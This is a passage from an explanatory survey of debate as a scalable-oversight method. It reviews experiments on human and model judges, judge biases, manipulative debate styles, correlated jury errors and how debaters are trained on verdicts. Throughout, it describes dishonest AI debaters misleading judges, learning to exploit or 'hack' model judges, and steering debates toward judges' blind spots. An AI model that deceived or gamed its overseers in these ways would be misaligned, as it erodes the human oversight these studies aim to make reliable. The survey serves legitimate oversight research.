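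Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, and debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right after 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. It also argued poorly, often repeating the same quotes and failing to answer its opponent's points.

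Accuracy was therefore higher in debates when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4 (84% compared with 78%), and lower in consultancies (74% compared with 80%). This is the pattern to hope for if debate is to keep working as AI systems become more capable. But neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one, so the pattern could be due to chance.

The main result isn't fully certain either. Only 19 people took part, as both debaters and judges, yet the statistical test treats every session as independent. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the set of debaters changed over those months. The researchers ran checks that partly address these problems.

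### AI debaters, with and without a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) kept the hidden text and had language models debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate in that study helped both people and weaker model judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. It could have made them less accurate, since persuasiveness also helps dishonest debaters, but here it seems to have helped honest debaters more.

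Access to a hidden text is a rather artificial advantage, however. An AI system may one day know more than its judge because it reasons better, and it can't always prove a point with a genuine quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, with weaker models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random.

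Carro and colleagues note that, on tasks without a hidden text, debate in that study gave no consistent advantage over judges answering the question alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate can beat consultancy without making judges more accurate than they would be alone. For example, a judge might score 80% alone, 79% after a debate and 70% after a consultancy.

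### Carro and colleagues' experiment

Carro and colleagues tested people without using a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, black hole images and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

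Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three statements of at most 100 words, at the same time as the other. The dishonest debater also had to stay consistent with a false general belief, in this case that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In its opening statement, it argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The honest debater cited Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in its opening statement.

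The 507 participants were English speakers recruited online, and each judged one topic. They first said which general belief they held, then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of participants who began with the true and the false general belief, so that they could see people change their minds in both directions.

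The table shows judges' accuracy before and after the debate. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests Carro and colleagues ran, which makes them larger.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
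| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

In the last two rows, the "after" figure comes from before the discussion began.

Consultants made people more confident but slightly less accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates. A developer who used people's confidence to choose between the two methods would therefore have preferred consultants.

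### The group that started below chance

The 16-point gain looks less impressive because the group started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. After the debate, 53 of 92 were right (57.6%), which isn't clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group started 10 points higher, so it had less room to improve.

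We can reduce this problem by looking separately at people who began right and people who began wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Began right, then changed | Began wrong, then changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

After a debate, people who began wrong were more than three times as likely to switch answers as people who began right. If the debate had only confused people, both groups should have switched about equally often. After a consultancy, the two rates were almost the same. At these rates, a group that began with exactly half its members right would have ended at about 62% accuracy after a debate and 49% after a consultancy.

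Participants in the two discussion conditions also read a debate alone before talking to anyone, so their answers provide another check. Adding them to the main debate group gives 324 people, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Of these people, 58 moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it. The gain shrinks to about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16, but it no longer depends on a group whose initial accuracy happened to be low.

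Debate probably helped these judges, but by less than the headline figure. About four in ten were still wrong afterwards. Those who began with the false general belief were right 20% of the time before the main debate and 44% of the time after it, which is still below chance.

The scores may be modest partly because the judges could check very little. Carro and colleagues told them not to consult the internet or any other source, and the debaters had no genuine quotes to show. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's claim that it existed. Domain experts also didn't verify the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote, so a few of the "correct" answers could be disputed.

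More confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who read a debate alone or before discussing it with others, 61% were right. Among the roughly 28% who ended with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right. Training could use only these confident verdicts, but a quarter of them would still be wrong.

### Does the lesson carry over?

In one condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned that commercial supersonic aircraft existed should find this easier.

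Accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, almost the same as the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the evidence is thin. The 58.4% score wasn't significantly above chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so transfer could be complete or largely absent. The "before" score of 50.6% also comes from a different question, which may have been easier or harder.

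### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 participants who had read debates into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read about the same statement, and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was significant with both methods (p = .028 for each).

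The gain of 19 points is larger than the gain for individuals because voting exaggerates whatever tendency the members have. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each individual is right 46% of the time, the majority is right 44% of the time. If individual accuracy rises to 59%, as it did for these participants, the majority is right 63% of the time. The 13-point gain for individuals would therefore be a 19-point gain for groups. By the same arithmetic, a majority is less accurate than its members when they are wrong more often than right.

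Weighted voting had the highest score of any method, but its lead over simple voting was only two groups out of 72, the same as before the debate. Carro and colleagues also put the groups together only during the analysis, from data they already had.

Actual discussion of the debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In chat rooms of two to four people, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to speak, accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after 3 to 10 minutes of discussion. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, each defending one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

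### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to weaker AI models. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, and the effect of the debates varied by model.

| Model judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
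| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | under .01 |

Gemma, a small open model, ended up guessing. A consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To make the model judges more like people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 judges given the false belief became slightly less accurate, falling from 13% to 8%. Carro and colleagues had told the models to argue from their assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these results may show which instruction a model followed rather than what convinced it.

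Panels of model judges brought little benefit. Increasing a panel from three members to seven made no significant difference, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels that didn't have to agree, outnumbered copies changed their answer 26% of the time when they were right but only 18% of the time when they were wrong.

Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven drawn from different models. Those panels also had varied invented personalities, so we can't tell whether the mix of models or the personalities caused the gain. The failures are a warning for developers who hope to save money by replacing human judges with copies of one model, since the copies are likely to share the same errors.

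### Why the human studies disagree

| Study | What judges could see | Debaters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | The whole story, for 90 seconds | People who didn't answer each other | Story and quotes without arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The whole story, for up to five minutes | People, with one reply to each argument | Story and quotes without arguments | No gain |
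| Michael and colleagues | Only the quotes debaters chose | People, mostly trained debaters | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Carro and colleagues | No source | Claude Opus 4.5 | Judges' own earlier answers | 41.3% to 57.6% |

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the evidence, while Michael and colleagues tested whether adding a second adviser helps a judge who has only one. The answer can be no in the first case and yes in the second without contradiction. The accuracy figures aren't comparable because the two teams selected different questions for their judges.

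Michael and colleagues suspect that hiding the story mattered because it forced judges to rely on the debate. A direct test would give the same debates to some judges with the story and to others without it, but none of these human studies did this. Evidence from model judges supports their suspicion. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate had clearer benefits on tasks with a hidden text than on tasks without one, though the tasks differed in other ways too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses the cause more directly. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

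Debate may work best when it supplies facts the judge lacks, which may also explain why people became more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment while most model judges didn't. A model that can already answer 85% of the questions needs few new facts. Gemma fits this explanation less well, because it could answer fewer questions than the other models without debate, yet its accuracy fell the most. It may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap between debaters and judges independently of other factors.

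Longer debates are a less promising explanation. Parrish and colleagues added a round of replies and saw no improvement, and extra turns didn't help untrained model debaters either. Michael and colleagues think it matters that a debate can always continue, because a liar then can't count on having the last word. None of these studies tested that separately. Michael and colleagues also let judges ask questions, but human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates became more accurate without asking any, so questions can't be essential.

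There is better evidence that the debaters' skill matters, since *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* changed it deliberately and accuracy rose. The judges' skill could matter just as much. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were mostly experienced debaters who learned the correct answer after every session, and the better half were right in at least 90% of human debates. Those in the study by Carro and colleagues were members of the public who saw one debate each. No experiment has yet tested both kinds of judge on the same debates, so we don't know how much of the difference between 84% and 58% is due to practice.

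## What sways judges besides the truth

An accuracy score measures how often a judge is wrong but not why, and the reason matters for training. If judges err at random, most of the errors will cancel out as developers collect more verdicts. But if judges err in a predictable direction, debaters trained on their verdicts can learn that bias. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

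### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. For example, the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is easy to accept because roses are flowers. But the reasoning is bad, since an argument of the same form would show that dogs are flowers because they need water too.

Relying on earlier beliefs is sometimes reasonable. Someone who reads a clever proof that 1 equals 2 should suspect an error before finding it. But a judge makes a mistake when she counts a belief twice, first as her starting point and again when she decides how good the evidence against it is.

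Suppose a judge thinks a false claim is 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The honest debater presents a fact that is eight times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. That should bring the odds down to 1 to 2, or 33%, and the honest debater should win. But if the judge dislikes the conclusion the fact supports and treats the fact as only twice as likely, the odds fall only to 2 to 1. She still thinks the false claim is 67% likely to be true, so the dishonest debater wins.

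In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 percentage points more accuracy than confident ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Confident beliefs should be harder to shift, but even confident judges may have found these beliefs easy to give up, because few people care much about questions such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed.

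Rahman and colleagues tested judges on contested claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and concluded that debate helped. Carro and colleagues report that the study used both human and model judges, sorted by prior belief into a mainstream group and a sceptical one. Carro and colleagues changed one feature of this design by giving each person only one debate, because someone who judges several may carry an impression from one to the next.

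Experiments with model judges show how belief bias could make a debate counterproductive. Carro and colleagues assigned opposite beliefs to copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in panels of three, and the debates pushed the copies further apart. Accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among copies with the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose instead, from 4% to 20%.

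### Debate as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, check facts she wouldn't have known to look for, and set a bias aside once a debater points it out. A weak judge may welcome statements that reinforce her bias, accept misleading evidence, and reject the explanation of what is wrong with it. Debaters trained on her verdicts will then get better at misleading her.

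Irving and Askell suggest testing debate on a known bias. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs in response to real job advertisements, randomly giving each applicant a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name changed how often employers replied, even when the CVs were otherwise identical. A debate on whether to call an applicant back might reduce this bias, because a debater who argued from the name would sound openly racist to at least some judges.

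Amplification could also make the bias worse. A debater could appeal to the same prejudice without mentioning the name, for example by asking whether the applicant would "fit in" with the team. Irving and Askell warn that a system might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because that sounds more convincing. The proposed experiment would also differ from the original, in which the employers didn't know anyone was studying them.

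If debate amplifies both strengths and weaknesses, it should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. Irving and Askell call this model "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They also don't know whether people are above or below the threshold.

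Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's starting belief matters as well as her ability. After the same set of debates, GPT-5.2 became more accurate when it had no assigned belief, but its accuracy fell from 17% to 6% when it was assigned the false belief. An assigned belief is a crude substitute for a real conviction, but if people behave similarly, developers could not rely on any single test of general ability to decide whose verdicts to trust.

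### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Judges' beliefs about the AI system can also sway them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluators may assume a model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and neglect evidence against it.

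In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking to the model. Half first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both possible answers, which resembles a debate without replies.

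Reading both arguments gave people no overall advantage, but it did make them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. For example, if GPT-4 got a quarter of the questions wrong, and the arguments raised accuracy by 12 points on those and lowered it by 4 points on the rest, overall accuracy would stay the same. Developers might still want the arguments if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

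In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Checking facts can reassure a judge instead of protecting her if she mostly looks for, or notices, evidence that fits the answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. The extra messages may not have caused the errors, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The result still casts doubt on the idea that careful questioning explained the success.

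A person working with an assistant might outscore the assistant alone partly by answering when they know and otherwise trusting the assistant. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the assistant gets 60% of the rest right. Together they score 30% + 70% × 60% = 72%, without anyone evaluating an argument. This advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

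Simply deferring to the adviser is therefore a demanding baseline for debate. In open consultancy, a single adviser argues for the answer it has chosen, and a judge who always accepts that answer is right as often as the adviser. Recchia and colleagues note that both their study and an earlier one with model judges found even this fairly weak method hard to beat reliably.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

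In ordinary consultancy, half the consultants defend a wrong answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In the same study, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Debate can cancel out the effect of skilled advocacy because both answers have an advocate. Suppose skilled advocacy adds 2 points to whichever answer it supports, and being true adds half a point. If a consultant defends the false answer, it leads by 1.5 points. Under the formula that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability, the judge then accepts it 82% of the time. In a debate, both answers get the 2 points, so the true answer leads by half a point and the judge picks it 62% of the time.

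Studies of how well AI systems persuade people on their own are evidence about the danger of a lone adviser, but they don't directly measure the danger in a debate. That danger depends on whether one side can gain an advantage that the other can't match or expose. If the true answer leads by half a point, and a trick adds a point to the false answer that the honest debater can't counter, the false answer then leads by half a point.

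### Slanted debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested such advantages at Brown University using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The judges hadn't read the stories. Each debater described the scene, argued its case, and then replied to its opponent. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent any.

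For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative style. They applied each of four styles to each side and made two versions of each combination, for a total of 68 debates across the stories. The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned an extra 50 cents if they identified the culprit.

| Style | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% confidence interval |
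|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Used early information to fix the judge's first impression | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used bad reasoning, such as misstating the other side's case | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal terms that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

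No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the data don't show that any style worked better than another. With so few judges per style, each interval includes both no effect and a large one. The combined effect is much clearer. If style made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 1,000.

Participants sided with the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a manipulative style, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Switching which speaker was manipulative therefore changed about 17 verdicts in 100. Liu and colleagues' measure, 8.6 points, is half of that difference.

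The styles helped whichever side used them, honest or not. If both debaters learned them, the effects might cancel out, as persuasive skill does in the calculation above. But verdicts during training would then depend partly on which debater used the styles better, and a liar has more reason to rely on style when the evidence is against its answer.

### How far to trust the 8.6 points

Liu and colleagues chose the manipulated debates partly for their persuasiveness. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. They regenerated the rest. A manipulation picked at random would probably have less effect on people. Training would select for persuasiveness much more strongly, because it favours whatever wins over a very large number of debates.

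The experiment's relevance to debate is also weakened because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's statements. To keep everything else constant, they left the opponent's statements as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent never replied to the fallacy, the jargon or the extra length. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but here the opponent had no chance to refute the manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that judges often fail to resist these styles unaided, but not whether an opponent who points them out could help.

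The verbose debaters also gave an additional reason for their conclusion, so length may not be the only cause of the largest shift. There were only four stories, and the statistical model has no term for the story, so we can infer little from the interval about what would happen with other stories.

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But that debater spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first pair may simply have had easier mysteries. Across all four stories, judges were right slightly more than half the time, about as often as if they had guessed, although the task was hard because the alternative to the culprit was the most suspicious innocent suspect.

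### What judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate named the manipulated side, and 11% identified the style. Those who named the manipulated side had chosen it in their verdicts 48% of the time, while everyone else had chosen it 63% of the time. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or people may have been more willing to call a side biased after deciding against it.

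Among the 242 participants who explained their decisions in writing, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who emphasised other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence, but don't claim this would have the same effect. Physical evidence may have been prominent in the stories where the culprit was easiest to identify.

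### Why consistent errors are worse than random ones

In 2025, Irving, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), considered what judges' errors mean for the theory of debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He treats human judgment as a function that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness. If people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, a debate protocol can ask it repeatedly and take the majority answer. If people consistently get it wrong, asking again produces the same wrong answer, so the protocol has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

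Debaters make this worse because they influence which question the judge has to decide. Suppose people are wrong about only 2% of ordinary questions. A liar who knows which ones can steer debates towards them, perhaps so often that half of all debates end on one. The judge is then wrong in at least half the debates, though her judgment is no worse than before. Voudouris (2026) makes this argument in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* about debaters that steer towards a judge's "cognitive blind spots". Such steering is a form of judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues cite a case in which debaters trained with a model judge did learn to exploit it.

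Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury as a partial remedy. How well this works depends on whether jurors make the same mistakes. In the table, each juror gets 20% of questions wrong, and the jury decides by majority vote. In the middle column, all jurors get the same 10% of questions wrong, and each has an independent one in nine chance of getting any other question wrong.

| Jurors | Wrong verdicts if all errors are independent | If half the errors are shared | If all errors are shared |
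|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |

When jurors err independently, a jury of eleven makes only about a seventeenth as many mistakes as a single juror. When some of their errors are shared, adding jurors soon removes the random errors but not the shared ones, which stay at 10%. If debaters then learn to steer half of all debates to a question that fools everyone, the jury of eleven will be wrong half the time. Its wrong verdicts will usually be unanimous, which makes them harder to suspect.

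A majority vote also magnifies a shared bias that makes each juror more likely to be wrong than right. If a loaded question fools each juror 60% of the time, a jury of three is wrong 65% of the time and a jury of eleven 75%. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem on this danger, and Voudouris gives the same warning.

Errors can also overlap without being identical. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small model judges, expresses the effect in a formula. If K judges each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

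(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Nine uncorrelated judges cut the variance to a ninth of a single judge's. With a correlation of about 0.44, the panel's variance is 4.5 times as large, so the nine are worth only two independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of model judges was worth about that much, and that its best member did better than the whole panel. In *SLMJury*, ten different juries of three scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost.

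Checking jurors on ordinary questions may not reveal the overlap in their errors, which could look independent there and still coincide on the few questions that debaters seek out. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes a similar weakness in debates that combine several pieces of evidence by majority vote. A dishonest debater can supply pieces that pass every check the judge could run but share a hidden flaw, so the extra pieces add little safety.

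### Planning for errors nobody can locate

Irving proposes a debate rule for when people are wrong about a small share ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may change the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can therefore win exactly when some argument for her claim would hold up no matter which questions the errors affected.

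Bob can't write out his choice for every possible question, so Irving adapts cross-examination. Developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. When they need a human answer, they ask Cliff whether Bob will overwrite it, and they reset Cliff each time so his choices don't depend on earlier ones. They also test Cliff on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff may have to plan in advance for a very large number of questions.

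A more basic problem is what "all questions" means. Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally face and those on which trained debates end. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but if debates mostly end on that 1%, people's accuracy on the rest provides no assurance. Developers can run debates to see where they end, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those final questions correctly.

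Wei Dai raised another difficulty in a reply to Irving's post. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular bridge is safe, and ε is 1% of everything people might be asked. Questions about that bridge make up far less than 1%, so Bob could overwrite all of them and defeat any argument Alice makes. Dai's own example was whether a given computer program will ever stop running. He suspected Alice would have little chance unless she could prove her answer without human help.

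Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known answer to compare people's judgments with. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers for comparison by spending more, for example on expert teams with plenty of time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". The largest allowance for error that still permits useful work could be smaller than the error people actually make.

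### Finding and training better judges

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", because similar efforts have worked in forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals, and continued to do so for years. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even one or two years later, and the best forecasters did better still in teams.

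Researchers can check forecasts against later events, but to test judges they would have to use questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to questions without them. Irving and Askell also suggest comparing judges' verdicts with those of other judges. That would identify careless judges, but it would also reward those who share the majority's bias. Using experts wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since knowing a subject is different from evaluating arguments about it, and expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

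Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing the checklists that researchers have proposed to help courtroom judges avoid intuitive errors. A debate judge could rate the evidence for each side, the logic of each argument and the replies to objections before giving a verdict. This seems worth testing with debaters that have trained against judges who use the checklist. Otherwise a study would show only that the checklist works against debaters that haven't adapted to it.

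### Varying the jury

A jury works best when its members make different mistakes, so developers should choose people who err in different ways, which isn't the same as choosing people of different ages or occupations. Majority votes raised accuracy after the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment, so those judges can't all have made the same mistakes. Copies of a single model make a poor jury because they share the same errors.

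Opposed prior beliefs are a less certain source of variety. If half the jurors believe a claim, half reject it, and all of them judge arguments by whether they agree with the conclusion, the vote will be close whatever the debaters say. The jury won't have found the truth, but the close vote shows developers that they shouldn't rely on the verdict. If the jurors had all shared one belief, their verdict would have been just as biased, but developers would have had no sign of it.

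### Restricting what debaters may say

Developers could also restrict debaters to styles that people judge well. Irving and Askell guess that calm, factual statements are easier to judge than emotional ones, but they acknowledge that the reverse could be true. The four styles in the detective debates differ in how easy they are to control. A word limit stops a debater from winning by length. Jargon is harder to ban because some technical terms are necessary, though developers could require debaters to define each one. A rule against fallacies is of little use on its own, since somebody has to recognise them and the judges lacked that skill.

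The wording of the question also sways judges. Irving and Askell note that expressing probabilities as frequencies may reduce some known biases. "Ten of every 1,000 patients" is often easier to reason about than "1% of patients", especially when a judge must combine several figures.

### Declining to answer

If people judge some kinds of question badly, developers can stop using debate for them. Irving and Askell call giving up in these cases "our most powerful intervention". They argue that a system can usually fall back safely by delaying, gathering more information or leaving the decision to further human discussion. They expect few long-term safety decisions to require an immediate choice, as when a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other.

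Declining to train on a verdict requires some sign that it is unreliable, such as an unsure judge or a divided jury. Consistent bias often produces neither sign, because people who share a false belief can be both confident and unanimous. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in wrong answers after checking them. Developers can therefore rely on declining most safely for the kinds of question that experiments have shown people get wrong, such as judgments with a known racial bias. It protects much less against a bias that only the debaters have discovered.

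## Training debaters on the judge's verdicts

Each verdict that developers use becomes a reward, which changes how the debaters argue next time. Training takes tens of thousands of verdicts, so researchers have used AI models as judges. This limits what we can learn about people from their results.

### One training step

In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where one model plays both solver and critic, a training step goes roughly like this:

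1. The software draws a batch of problems.
2. The model writes a solution to each. It reasons privately first, and the critic and judge see only the finished solution.
3. The same model, now with the critic's instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
4. The model judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
5. The solver's reward is the share of votes accepting the solution, and the critic's is the share rejecting it. Six acceptances out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25.
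6. The software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded statements more likely. The judge stays the same.

The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting half a point from each would make the game zero-sum without changing the incentives. Penalties are an exception, because a critic that exceeds its word limit loses points that the solver doesn't gain.

A reward of 0.25 could be good or bad, depending on how hard the solution was to attack. The software therefore picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several versions of that turn. Suppose it writes four critiques of the same solution, and they earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A standard method is to subtract the average, 0.25, from each reward, which leaves 0, +0.25, 0 and −0.25. The update then makes critiques like the second more likely and those like the fourth less likely.

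After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer, as the 2018 proposal allows.

### Why a model does most of the judging

Even a small training run has too many debates for people to judge them all. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) held eight debates on each of 64 problems at every step, or 512 debates per step. A run of 100 steps would take 51,200 debates and cost about $250 in computing. If a person needed five minutes for each verdict, judging them all would take about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work. The problem is worse for longer tasks. Kenton and colleagues point out in a post about their experiments that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

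Irving and colleagues expected this problem in 2018. They proposed collecting human verdicts on some debates, training a model to predict the verdicts, and letting the model judge most of the other debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model judge could be less capable than the debaters and need less training data.

A model judge can stand in for people only if it agrees with them about debates it hasn't seen before. If the reward depends on the judge's confidence, that confidence also has to match how people split. For example, if people split 70 to 30 over a debate and the model judge is 99% sure of the majority's choice, the winning debater gets almost the full reward for an argument that three in ten people rejected.

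The judge model also has to keep agreeing with people as training changes the debates. Irving and colleagues suggest measuring this agreement by showing the same debates to both. Developers could do this with 300 debates each from the beginning, middle and end of a run. The check would take 900 human verdicts instead of 51,200, and each estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points if agreement were around 85%. If agreement fell, developers could collect new verdicts and retrain the judge, much as Christiano and colleagues did for the Pong player.

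Even a perfect model of human judgment would reproduce people's biases, so debaters could learn to exploit those biases without arguing in front of a person.

### Cycles, turn order and gambles

Irving and colleagues worried that self-play might never converge. Both debaters might learn to expose lies while learning to be honest. But once neither lies, exposing lies no longer helps them win, and they might forget how to do it. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while, until the other relearned the skill. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier in the run sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo used a pool, but later versions did not.

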